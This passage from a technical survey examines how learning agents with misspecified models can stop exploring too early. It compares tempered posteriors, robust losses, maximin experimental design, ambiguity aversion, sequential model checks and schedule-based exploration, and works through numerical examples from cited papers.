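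The authors describe their wrong-model experiment as "evilly chosen" and say that more study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same trouble. The strongest theorem for SafeBayes, which Grünwald proved in 2012, also requires a fixed limit on how strongly any single observation can favour one hypothesis over another, and there is no such limit when the noise is normal.

A bigger difficulty for an explorer is that these data did not depend on what the learner believed. A seller locked in at a price of 4 has a posterior concentrated on the curve that best fits the data at that price. SafeBayes selects a much smaller $\alpha$ only when the ordinary posterior is not concentrated, so it gives this seller no reason to change anything.

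### Does the power matter once there is plenty of data?

The choice of $\alpha$ usually matters very little for prediction. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior concentrates, every $\alpha$ within a fixed positive range gives nearly the same forecasts, whether the model is correct or wrong.

They first illustrated it with normal data, trying values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100 on 1,000 simulated datasets. All values above a threshold predicted about equally well, and that threshold shrinks as the sample grows. Cross-validation, which scores each value on data points left out of the calculation, often gave zero or infinity as the best $\alpha$. Small samples are an exception, as the choice still made a difference in some datasets of 100 yes-or-no observations.

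This does not contradict Grünwald and van Ommen, whose ordinary posterior had failed to concentrate at the sample sizes where tempering helped. It does mean that tempering cannot correct a model's probabilities once the posterior has concentrated. As the data grow, a tempered posterior approaches the same best-fitting wrong model as the ordinary one, and McLatchie and colleagues point out that this model's forecasts are miscalibrated. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) gives the example of a straight line fitted to data from a sine curve. With 15, 50 and then 250 points, the ordinary posterior narrowed steadily around a line that was wrong almost everywhere. With $\alpha=0.1$, the posterior after 250 points would be about as narrow as the ordinary one after 25, and it would keep narrowing as data were added.

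Tempering can still greatly change how an agent explores when it barely changes the agent's forecasts. Suppose an agent has observed an arm 1,000 times, with a noise variance of 1. Its forecast for the next reward has a variance of 1.001 with the ordinary posterior and 1.01 with $\alpha=0.1$. But the standard deviation of its belief about the arm's average reward rises from 0.03 to 0.1. If the arm looks 0.1 worse than another arm whose average reward the agent knows, Thompson sampling tries it about once in 1,300 rounds with the ordinary posterior and about once in six with the tempered one. A value of $\alpha$ that hardly affects forecasts can therefore make an explorer lose a lot of reward, or give it many more chances to discover a mistake.

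A designer could also lower $\alpha$ as data accumulate, so that the whole record never counts for more than a fixed number $c$ of observations. The posterior then never concentrates. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posteriors, which McLatchie and colleagues exclude from their theorem, have this property. In the self-confirming market, however, the cap would have to be less than one observation to keep the seller from getting stuck. If $c$ is above 1, the seller still ends up strongly favouring one price. With $c=3$, a seller stuck at a price of 4 tries the better price only about once in 400 rounds.

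### Tempered Bayesian optimisation

An optimiser can make better use of tempering, because its usual rules depend on its current uncertainty and not on how much it would learn from the next measurement. Tempering widens the confidence band near past measurements, which tends to raise expected improvement there. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, combined tempering with expected improvement and proposed a way to choose $\alpha$ during the search.

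After each measurement, their schedule compares the optimiser's past errors with the errors it should have expected:

$$\hat\alpha_t=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of }(s^2+\hat\sigma^2)}{\text{average of }(s^2+\text{squared error})}}\right\}$$

Here $s^2$ is the model's variance at each setting just before the optimiser measured there, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance. If $s^2$ averages 0.5, the noise variance is 1 and the squared errors average 4.5, then $\hat\alpha_t$ is $\sqrt{1.5/5}$, or about 0.55. If the model's errors shrink until only noise is left, $\hat\alpha_t$ returns to 1. If the model stays wrong by a constant amount on average, $\hat\alpha_t$ settles at a fixed value below 1.

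Li and Luo tested the schedule on 61 very noisy benchmark problems, running each method five times per problem. After a few initial measurements, they allowed ten more per parameter being tuned. The table gives the number of problems on which the tempered optimiser found a better final setting, followed by the number for the ordinary one. Probability of improvement is the rule of measuring where the chance of beating the current best is highest, however small the gain. Expected squared improvement gives more weight to large gains.

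| Noise | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Expected squared improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31–25 | 39–17 | 28–28 |
| Normal with occasional large errors | 35–25 | 37–22 | 34–24 |
| Uneven | 25–33 | 36–18 | 31–26 |
| Student-t (frequent extreme values) | 31–26 | 28–31 | 31–27 |

Tempering did best with expected improvement under normal and uneven noise. The one-sided p-values were 0.005 and 0.013, so neither result would pass a strict correction for twelve comparisons, which requires about 0.004. Results under Student-t noise were mixed. The uneven noise was only mildly uneven, with a variance at most a quarter higher near the best setting than far from it.

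A further test searched for the most magnetic alloy of iron, gallium and palladium, using a simulation based on 278 real measurements. After 30 steps, expected improvement reached an average reading of 7.26 volts with tempering and 6.21 without. Tempering lowered the average for two rules that explore more, from 7.44 to 6.77 for expected squared improvement and from 6.54 to 6.11 for a rule based on information about the maximum. These averages come from only ten runs, but they fit the idea that tempering helps an optimiser that explores too little and makes one that already explores enough waste measurements.

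Li and Luo's theory also warns against heavy tempering. For a fixed $\alpha$, their regret bound has two main parts. The part that comes from noise shrinks as $\alpha$ falls. The other part depends on how complicated the true function is, and is proportional to

$$B\sqrt{\frac{T\,\gamma_{T,\alpha}}{\log(1+\alpha/\sigma^2)}}$$

where $B$ measures the function's complexity and $\gamma_{T,\alpha}$ is the most information that $T$ tempered measurements could provide. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the fraction $\gamma_{T,\alpha}/\log(1+\alpha/\sigma^2)$ rises to $T/2$, so this part of the bound grows in proportion to $T$ and guarantees nothing. An optimiser that barely believes its measurements keeps its estimate close to the prior average and misses real peaks as well as imaginary ones. The theorem doesn't cover the changing $\alpha$ that the experiments used, and Li and Luo leave that case open.

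The schedule can use errors only from settings the optimiser has measured, and a better theorem would not remove this limitation. On Wang and de Freitas's function with a broad hill and a narrow spike, an optimiser that has measured only the hill can predict those measurements well. Its $\alpha$ then stays close to 1, and nothing directs the search towards the spike.

Even when the schedule does detect an error, lowering $\alpha$ may be the wrong response. The seller locked in at a price of 4 expects average sales of 4 and gets 5.5. Its squared errors average 3.25, whereas noise alone would give 1. The schedule would therefore set $\alpha$ to about 0.55. The only effect would be that the seller updates about half as fast in the same direction, despite good evidence that its model is wrong.

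### Tempered Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, a wider posterior produces more varied draws and therefore more exploration. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any fixed $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, near-optimal regret bounds hold in slot-machine problems. The proof covers many kinds of prior and reward but assumes that the model contains the true reward distributions.

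Their experiments fit what happens to the tempered seller. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps the prior influential for longer, which helps when the prior is informative and reduces reward when it is wrong. They also examined how regret varied between runs. When the main danger was committing to an arm slightly worse than the best, regret in the worst runs was highest with $\alpha$ near 1, and moderate tempering reduced it. For a designer who cares more about avoiding a disaster than about average regret, this is a better argument for tempering than any change in the average.

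Problems with many unknown quantities may call for much stronger tempering. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on a weighted sum of $d$ features of an action, with unknown weights. Earlier researchers could prove good regret bounds for this case only after artificially widening the distribution from which the agent draws. They presented the widening as a technical device, but Jaiswal and colleagues show that it amounts to tempering.

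Their proof needs the agent to draw an optimistic hypothesis often enough, meaning one under which the truly best action looks at least as good as it really is. Without tempering, the guaranteed chance of such a draw shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Setting $\alpha$ to about $1/d$ keeps it above a constant level. The regret over $T$ rounds is then at most of order

$$d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}\,\log T$$

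They also construct problems in which the tempered algorithm's regret is at least of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, so a better proof could not improve the $d^{3/2}$ dependence. The best lower bound for any algorithm is of order $d\sqrt T$. With 100 features, the tempered agent's regret could be about ten times higher than necessary.

This theorem also assumes a correct model, and Jaiswal and colleagues list wrong models as future work. Their conditions also exclude problems where the agent can keep repeating an action from which it learns nothing, as the gambler does with the safe arm. The result supports tempering as protection against too little exploration in a large but correct model, but it does not cover the seller's case.

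The methods for choosing $\alpha$ can therefore disagree widely. With 50 unknown quantities, the $1/d$ rule suggests a value of about 0.02, while SafeBayes chose about 0.4 for polynomials of degree up to 50. The $1/d$ rule is designed to guarantee enough exploration when the model is right, while SafeBayes is designed to improve predictions when the model is wrong and the agent doesn't choose its data. Of the methods described here, only Li and Luo's schedule is meant for an agent that may have a wrong model and chooses its own data, but it has no regret guarantee.

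## Do robust losses and worst-case reasoning do better?

Tempering discounts every observation by the same factor. Some newer methods discount only the observations that look unreliable, and others plan for the worst case among models close to the agent's own. These methods can protect an agent from bad data, but a cautious agent also expects to learn less from each observation, so it can stop exploring sooner.

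### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

A Gibbs posterior uses a chosen loss function in place of the negative log-likelihood:

$$P_\omega(h\mid o)\propto P(h)\,e^{-\omega\,\ell_h(o)}$$

The loss $\ell_h(o)$ is large when hypothesis $h$ fits observation $o$ poorly, and the learning rate $\omega$ sets how much weight the data get. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the formula gives the ordinary posterior at $\omega=1$ and a tempered posterior at smaller values of $\omega$.

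A different loss can change which hypothesis an agent ends up believing. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 4, and the agent measures it with noise of variance 1. The true value is 0, but a faulty instrument returns 30 in one reading out of ten. The readings then average 3, which is closer to 4 than to 0, so both the ordinary posterior and a tempered one concentrate on 4. With a loss that gives little weight to surprising readings, the 30s have almost no effect, and the agent concludes that the value is 0.

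Barlas and colleagues mainly use a loss of this type, called weighted score matching. It measures how far the slope of the model's log-probability at each reading differs from the slope of the true one, and multiplies the squared difference by a weight proportional to

$$\left(1+\frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the reading the agent expects, and $c$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With $c=2$, a reading 2 away from $\gamma$ gets half the full weight, and a reading 20 away gets about 1%.

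This weighting is risky for an agent with a bad prior, because if $\gamma$ is wrong, accurate readings look faulty and the agent discounts the evidence that would correct $\gamma$. An earlier rule set $c$ to the standard deviation of the model's forecast, which can shrink before $\gamma$ is right. Barlas and colleagues start with a large $c$ and lower it on a fixed schedule, so the agent has time to learn roughly what to expect.

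Their planner also uses the loss to choose experiments. The Gibbs expected information gain is the KL divergence between the Gibbs posterior and the prior, averaged over possible outcomes. The average weights each outcome in proportion to $\sum_h P(h)\,e^{-\omega\ell_h(o)}$, so outcomes that the agent would distrust count for less in the plan too.

These weights are not forecasts, and the average posterior under them need not equal the prior. Barlas and colleagues show that the Gibbs gain is a mutual information plus an extra KL divergence. So the proof that a Bayesian agent's total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior doesn't automatically apply here.

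### Four design problems

Barlas and colleagues tested the planner on four problems, each in three versions: with a correct model, with outliers the model did not allow for, and with the wrong noise distribution. They compared it with the standard Bayesian planner, random choice, and Tang and colleagues' planner. They also combined the Gibbs posterior with ordinary planning and with random choice, to see whether choosing different experiments helped beyond the better updating.

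| Problem | Experiments | $\omega$ | Result for the Gibbs planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a linear regression from a bad prior | 10 | 1 | Often better than the standard planner with the scheduled $c$, worse with the earlier rule |
| Choosing times in a drug study | 5 | 0.2 | Behind the standard planner when the model was right, often best when it was wrong |
| Learning someone's preferences from choices between baskets of goods | 10 | 0.6 | Low error in all three versions |
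| Locating two hidden objects | 30 | 0.4 | Similar to the standard planner when the model was right, better with outliers |

In the object search, the standard planner coped well with the wrong noise distribution, which was close to the one it assumed.

The drug study had the clearest trade-off. In the version with outliers, an experiment had a 50% chance of producing one, so Barlas and colleagues chose a low learning rate. That helped when the model was wrong, but with only five experiments the planner learned too slowly when the model was right. Raising the rate improved results with the right model but often worsened them with a wrong one. The user has to choose the rate before seeing any data, and Barlas and colleagues have no general method for choosing it.

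Tempering alone did badly in the same study. With $\omega=0.2$ and the ordinary likelihood, predictions under a wrong model got worse as the planner collected more data.

The choice of experiments also mattered. In the drug study and the object search with outliers, the Gibbs planner beat ordinary planning when both used the same Gibbs posterior. The special weights in the Gibbs gain made less difference. In a regression test with outliers, the average prediction error was 2.47 with those weights and 2.50 when the planner weighted outcomes by the model's own forecasts (standard error 0.10).

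### Planning against nature

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives the cautious update and the cautious gain from a single game. The experimenter chooses an experiment or a random mixture of experiments. An imaginary opponent called nature then chooses the true joint distribution of hypotheses and outcomes to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. Nature must choose from an ambiguity set, which contains the distributions whose average KL divergence from the experimenter's model does not exceed a fixed limit.

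The budget is equivalent to a price $\beta$ that nature pays for each unit of divergence. A high price means that the experimenter trusts the model. Abdulsamad and colleagues show that the worst-case gain, including what nature pays, is then a quantity called Sibson's $\alpha$-mutual information:

$$I_\alpha=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_o\Big[\sum_h P(h)\,P(o\mid h)^{\alpha}\Big]^{1/\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

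The tempered posterior with the same $\alpha$ is the best update against nature's choice, so tempering is justified against this particular kind of opponent.

Suppose the agent gives the risky arm a 20% chance of being good and sets $\beta=1$, so that $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The worst world nature can choose for the agent is one in which a good arm pays out about 56% of the time instead of 75%, and a bad arm about 29% instead of 25%, which makes the two harder to tell apart. One pull has an $I_\alpha$ of 0.063 bits, compared with an ordinary expected information gain of 0.123 bits. With $\alpha=0.1$, $I_\alpha$ is only 0.013 bits.

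Abdulsamad and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. In the first, the experimenter fitted a straight line and assumed normal noise, but the real noise produced more extreme values. In the second, the experimenter divided 100 people between two versions of a product, and the response rates varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the average error of the final estimates.

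| $\alpha$ | Line, random designs | Line, best designs | Product test, random designs | Product test, best designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

For the line, nearly all the improvement came from choosing good designs, and caution then lowered the error by only about 4%. In the product test, caution lowered the error by about 30%. Caution also improved the posterior's calibration. The ordinary posterior's credible regions contained the truth much less often than they should have, and lower values of $\alpha$ corrected this.

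For values of $\alpha$ between about 0.01 and 0.15, the cautious maximin planner gave nobody the first version of the product, while the Gibbs planner gave it to between 30 and 39 people. At $\alpha=0.147$, the maximin planner still had the lower average error, 0.071 against 0.076. But the simulation drew the true response rates from the experimenter's own prior. If that prior had been wrong about the first version, a test that gave it to nobody could not have revealed the mistake.

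Abdulsamad and colleagues also found that noisy estimates of the gain can make a planner choose badly if it always picks the experiment with the highest estimate. In a larger regression problem, that planner's average regret was 0.282, against 0.018 for a policy that randomised among promising designs. The gap was about as large at $\alpha=1$, so the noisy estimates caused it, not a wrong model.

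### Why caution can stop exploration

In both methods, the estimated gain goes to zero when the agent fully distrusts its model. Barlas and colleagues prove this for the Gibbs gain as $\omega$ goes to zero, because an agent that does not learn from data expects to learn nothing. Abdulsamad and colleagues prove it for Sibson's information as $\alpha$ goes to zero. With an unlimited budget, nature can make the outcome unrelated to the truth, so every experiment looks worthless.

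At moderate levels of distrust, tempering again leaves the agent more to learn but makes each observation teach it less. For one unknown average with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $v$, the estimated gain from the next measurement after $n$ tempered ones works out as

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{n+\sigma^2/(\alpha v)}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

The Gibbs gain with a tempered likelihood gives the same formula. The two effects still cancel when the prior is very vague, but with any other prior, lowering $\alpha$ lowers the estimated gain at every $n$.

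Suppose $v=\sigma^2$ and the agent stops when it expects to gain less than 0.05 bits from the next measurement. An ordinary Bayesian agent takes 13 measurements. An agent with $\alpha=0.1$ takes 4 and stops with ten times the posterior variance. This cautious agent is still very uncertain, but it gives each measurement so little weight that it expects too little information from another one to continue.

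A robust loss can also have the opposite effect. In Barlas and colleagues' regression problem, where the model was correct, the estimated gain, averaged over the available designs, changed as follows.

| Rule for $c$ | Gain at experiment 1 | Gain at experiment 10 | Prediction score at experiment 10 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled (slowest decline) | 1.158 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| Earlier rule | 0.969 | 0.123 | 0.938 |

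The earlier rule is the more cautious one. If the planners had stopped when these averages fell below 1, the more cautious planner would never have started. With a limit of 0.1, it would have kept experimenting after the other stopped. It still had a lot to learn because it had discarded good data, so a high estimated gain does not mean caution is helping.

Maximin design also works against long shots. For $\alpha$ near 1, Abdulsamad and colleagues give the approximation

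$$I_\alpha\approx I-\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\log\frac{P(h\mid o)}{P(h)}\right]$$

where $I$ is the ordinary expected gain. The last term penalises experiments whose results might teach the agent either very little or a great deal. An agent that is confidently wrong often needs exactly such an experiment, because from its point of view the test will probably confirm what it already believes.

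### Stopping with a set of priors

An agent that distrusts its prior can also use a set of priors. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies an agent that updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule and judges each plan by the prior under which that plan does worst. This behavior, which economists call ambiguity aversion, can make the agent search too long or stop too early.

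One of their examples is a theorist trying to prove a theorem. Suppose a proof turns up at an average rate of one a month if the theorem is true, and never if it is false. The right verdict scores 1, the wrong verdict scores 0, and each month of work subtracts 0.1. A Bayesian theorist gives up once the belief that the theorem is true falls to 10%, because the chance of finding a proof is then too low to justify more work. From a starting belief of 50%, this takes 2.2 months without a proof.

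An ambiguity-averse theorist might allow every prior from 20% to 80%. After a long, fruitless search, the main danger is rejecting a true theorem, so the highest belief in the set is the worst case. The theorist keeps searching until that belief falls to 10%, which takes 3.6 months.

At the start, the main danger is wasting months on a false theorem, so the worst case is given by the lower beliefs in the theorem. The theorist would like to commit to stopping after 2.1 months but foresees breaking that commitment. Auster and colleagues show that the best response is to quit at random early in the search. With these numbers, the theorist has about a 30% chance of quitting in the first month and a half if no proof appears. Otherwise, the search lasts up to 3.6 months. A theorist who did not foresee the long search would always continue to the end.

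More ambiguity makes both tendencies stronger. If the theorist allows every prior from 0 to 1, failure to find a proof never changes the set of priors, and the theorist quits at a constant rate of about 0.32 a month. The cost below which the theorist will search also falls, from 0.5 a month for a Bayesian who starts at 50% to 0.25 for a theorist who allows every prior. Searching still has value for the latter because a proof would settle the question under every prior except certainty that the theorem is false.

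The early stopping can also occur when evidence arrives gradually rather than in a sudden breakthrough. Auster and colleagues find that the agent stops while the most favourable belief in its set would still justify continuing, because it expects that if the evidence reversed, it would search for too long before accepting the other conclusion.

None of this helps the gambler who is too pessimistic to try the risky arm. The theorist's worst case can switch because each verdict is best in a different world. If one world is at least as good for the agent as the other, whatever the agent does, the agent behaves like a Bayesian with the most pessimistic prior in its set. A gambler whose set includes every probability from 1% to 20% that the risky arm is good therefore acts as if the probability were 1%. With 100 rounds left, that gambler never tries the arm, although a Bayesian with a prior of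 20% would.

### Adjusting caution to the evidence

The methods so far fix the level of caution in advance. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets it depend on how well the agent's models have explained the past. The agent updates its belief $\mu$ over models by Bayes' rule, but it values an action $a$ by

$$\sum_q \mu(q)\,\min_{p}\left\{\mathbb E_p[U(a)]+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_a)\right\}$$

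For each model $q$, the formula evaluates the action under a nearby distribution $p$ where it does badly, with a penalty for the distance between $p$ and $q$. The parameter $\lambda$ measures the agent's concern about misspecification. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the formula gives the ordinary expected payoff, and when $\lambda$ is very high, it gives the worst outcome the model allows. Lanzani's agent raises $\lambda$ when its models fit badly and lowers it when they fit well.

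In the earlier example, the agent is wrongly sure that a risky arm pays out 75% of the time, when the true rate is 60%, so it passes up a safe arm that pays 0.7. If the poor fit raises $\lambda$ to 1, the risky arm's value drops from 0.75 to 0.64, and Lanzani's version of the agent switches to the safe arm. Its models predict the safe arm's payoff perfectly, so their overall fit to the data gradually improves and $\lambda$ falls. Once $\lambda$ is below about 0.5, the agent tries the risky arm again.

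Lanzani proves that behaviour can cycle in this way and works out how often the agent takes each action in the long run. The paper's main application is a central bank that alternates between cautious and aggressive policies. The bank's models explain the consequences of the cautious policy well, so its confidence in them recovers until an aggressive policy exposes their faults again. The agent never calculates the value of information, so its returns to the risky action are not deliberate exploration.

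The long-run result depends on how harshly the agent judges its models. A lenient agent attributes too much of the misfit to chance and, if its actions converge, ends up in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as it would if it had no concern that its models might be wrong. An agent that is too demanding ends up guarding against the worst case permanently. An agent that judges its models by a likelihood-ratio test falls between the two. Lanzani shows that only this behaviour secures the best guaranteed payoff when the models are wrong and also performs consistently well when one of them is right.

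This agent can still stop too early. Extra concern lowers the value of actions with uncertain payoffs, so it can move the agent away from a bad risky arm but not towards a good one. The pessimistic gambler at the safe arm predicts every round perfectly and so has no reason to become concerned. Even when one of the models is correct, Lanzani's convergence result allows the agent to settle on an action that is best only under a false belief, as long as that belief correctly predicts the action's results.

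### Hypotheses that leave room for error

Another approach is to use less precise hypotheses. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) describes slot-machine problems in which each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set, which is a set of distributions. An adversary may pick a new distribution from the set each round. The agent has to learn which sets are correct, and its regret is how far its payoff falls below the best it could have guaranteed if it had known them. Kosoy proves upper bounds on this regret for hypothesis classes that resemble standard linear problems, and lower bounds for some special cases.

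Imprecise hypotheses can make a misspecified model correct. If "good" means any payout rate from 55% to 80%, instead of exactly 75%, an arm with a 60% rate fits the hypothesis, and the agent doesn't have to assume an exact rate that may be wrong.

The looser hypothesis also lowers the standard for success. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that matching the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. If the safe arm yields 0.57 a round, an agent that never leaves it has no regret by Kosoy's measure, because a good arm is guaranteed to yield only 0.55. The agent still loses 0.03 a round if the risky arm actually yields 0.60 on average. A proof of low regret therefore doesn't rule out premature satiation here. The wider the ranges, the more payoff the agent can miss without it counting as regret.

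## Can an agent notice that its model is wrong, or should it simply keep exploring?

When their models predict badly, Lanzani's agent becomes more cautious and Li and Luo's optimiser lowers $\alpha$. An agent could instead take bad predictions as a sign that it needs a different model. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the agent needs a separate test of whether any of them is good enough.

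### Testing the model against the data

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the agent's posterior. The agent that becomes practically certain of a 75% payout rate after 60 successes in 100 pulls fails this check, because an arm with that rate would give 60 or fewer successes less than once in a thousand tries of 100 pulls each.

The same check would catch many of the failures described so far. The seller stuck at a price of 4 expects average sales of 4 but gets 5.5, a gap of nearly five standard errors after only ten rounds. The check would also catch the seller who never stops experimenting.

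An agent that repeats an ordinary test after every observation will eventually reject a correct model by chance. Sequential tests avoid this by treating the test as a bet, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains. The agent starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against its own model, at odds that would be fair if the model were right. The amount it holds over time is called an "e-process". If the model is right, this amount has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by the same reasoning that applies to the ratio behind Neiswanger and Ramdas's confidence band. An agent that rejects its model only when the amount reaches 20 can therefore test the model as often as it likes.

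Suppose the agent tests the 75% rate by betting on 60%. Each success multiplies its money by 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, and each failure by 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. If 75% is right, the average factor is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is 60%, the money reaches 20 times its starting amount after about 60 pulls on average. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this is the sequential test Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, without its rule for accepting the model.

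The agent can test its model without knowing the right alternative in advance. It can bet on the rate that earlier pulls suggest, and *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) proves that such one-step-ahead predictions give a valid test. Here the test would take about 50% longer than if the agent knew the alternative.

Researchers already check their models during adaptive experiments. *Active Inference with People* (2026) compared a model's predictions with the outcomes halfway through two experiments. The predictions matched the outcomes well, but in the first experiment the model was slightly underconfident, which suggested adding a parameter.

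### Finding a replacement

A failed predictive check gives the agent little guidance on how to build a better model (*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, 2025). *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses a language model for this step. Its agent keeps a pool of scientific models, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses experiments that should distinguish between them. It also checks how well the best model predicts new data. If the error is too large, the language model proposes new candidates, and the agent scores them against all the data and keeps the best.

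This method needed fewer experiments than the methods Murphy compared it with, but it can still settle on a wrong model. After 15 experiments on simulated chemical reactions, the agent recovered one standard rate law exactly. For another reaction, it chose a law in which the rate levels off at high concentrations, although the true rate keeps rising, and its predictions missed the benchmark's accuracy threshold.

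### Errors that pass every check

Suppose a seller is certain that average sales are $8-p$ and therefore always charges 4, while true average sales are $6-0.5p$. Both formulas give 4 at that price, so the seller forecasts average sales correctly. It earns an average of 16 a round but could earn 18 by charging 6. No test of its sales data can reveal the mistake, because the two formulas differ only at prices it never charges.

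Telling the seller about the true curve wouldn't help if it judges models only by their fit to past sales, because the ratio of the two likelihoods would stay at one. *Which misspecifications persist* makes the general point that if people correctly predict the results of the actions they take, no rival model can explain their data better, even if they misjudge other actions.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that acts on one model while comparing it with a rival. The agent switches when the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the current model's passes a threshold. Ba finds that some wrong models survive even when the rival is correct and the data are infinite. A simple wrong model with a firm prior can be harder to displace than a complex correct model.

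A similar problem arises for language-model agents that write programs to predict their surroundings. *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which every wall seen so far is in column 7, so "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the observations equally well. An agent committed to one of these rules may never go where the rule would fail, so the paper also presents a version of the agent that keeps several programs and plans with one at a time.

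In their main test, a single program was enough for the agent to clear every level of 25 puzzle games, with 44% of the actions that people needed. They modelled these games as deterministic, so one wrong prediction was enough to reject a program. A seller with noisy sales needs many observations to reject a model, at prices it doesn't normally charge.

### How much is a better model worth?

An agent that suspects its model is wrong could pay for a better one, for example by hiring an expert. But it can't calculate the value of information in the usual way, because that requires a prior over the better models it might receive. Eilat and Eliaz (2025), in *Rational Misspecification*, propose an upper limit on what such an agent would pay that needs no prior. Let $a_0$ be the action the agent now plans to take. For any other model $g$ consistent with what the agent already knows, its regret from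 ignoring $g$ would be

$$R(g)=\max_a \mathbb E_g[U(a)]-\mathbb E_g[U(a_0)]$$

The limit is the largest such regret over all these models. If a better model costs more than this limit, the agent keeps its current one, and Eilat and Eliaz call such an agent "rationally misspecified".

The limit can be zero even when the agent knows very little. Suppose a safe action always yields 2 and a risky one yields either 3 or 1. The agent has seen one result from each and chooses the action with the higher average. A second risky result could lower the average from 3 to 2 or raise it from 1 to 2, but either way the risky action would only tie with the safe one, and the agent would have no reason to switch. It therefore won't give up any reward to see one more result from each action. As in the two-arm example, the information seems worthless because the agent looks only one step ahead.

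The limit can also fall below what the information is worth. In another example, a buyer bids for an object whose quality $q$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The object is worth $1.2q$ to the buyer, and the seller accepts any bid above $q$. The buyer knows the range of qualities and asking prices but doesn't know that objects with lower asking prices are worse, so it bids 0.3 and loses 0.036 on average. Someone offers the buyer separate price records for the better and worse halves of the objects. By Eilat and Eliaz's formula, the buyer would pay at most 0.0225 for them. The records would save it 0.027, because it would lower its bid to 0.15. The buyer undervalues the records because it would still misjudge the link between price and quality within each half.

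People who most need a better model may be the least willing to pay for it. Eilat and Eliaz describe people who choose whether to take a dietary supplement that has no effect on health. The supplement normalises a chemical in the blood, and people wrongly believe that this causes good health. If good health is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.3, two thirds of them take it. Those who take it would pay up to 0.3 for the truth, which is what the truth would save them. The others would pay up to 0.45 because they fear that they are missing a cure, although the truth would only confirm their choice. If experts can advise only a few people, they therefore advise those who don't take the supplement.

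More data can't always replace a better model. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) describes a farmer who learns about fertilisers faster by knowing that they all supply nitrogen. That knowledge loses its value with unlimited data, but the farmer starts from a correct prior and can test any combination of fertilisers. The seller who always charges 4 would still need the better model after a million rounds.

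### Exploring on a schedule

An agent can also explore without first calculating that exploration will increase its reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows why this might be necessary even if one of the agent's hypotheses is true. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that it will never give a reward. The agent values a reward 10% less for each step it has to wait. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. It then never tries the action again, because it always expects to lose more reward than it would gain. If the rewards start at step 1,000, the agent never gets them.

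Such an agent is not asymptotically optimal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position, whichever environment in its hypothesis class is the true one. Three designs achieve some version of asymptotic optimality.

BayesExp explores when its expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. In Leike's description, each period of exploration lasts an "effective horizon", the number of steps that contains nearly all the weight the agent gives to the future. If the agent values each step at 99% of the one before, 459 steps contain 99% of the weight. BayesExp disregards expected punishment while it explores. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to the hypothesis that leaving its routine leads to hell, and one attempt would settle the question. Its expected information gain is then 0.08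 bits, so it will try leaving when the threshold eventually falls below that.

An agent can take a long time to start exploring. An agent that gives the risky arm a one-in-a-million chance of being good has only about 0.00002 bits left to learn. If the threshold in round $t$ is $1/t$ bits, the agent can't start exploring before about round 47,000.

Thompson sampling needs a small change outside slot-machine problems, because some discoveries take many steps in a row. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues have the agent draw one hypothesis and follow its best plan for a whole effective horizon before drawing again. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps returning to the plan that is best in it. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero, but give no rate. Their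 proof that average regret also goes to zero requires an environment where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

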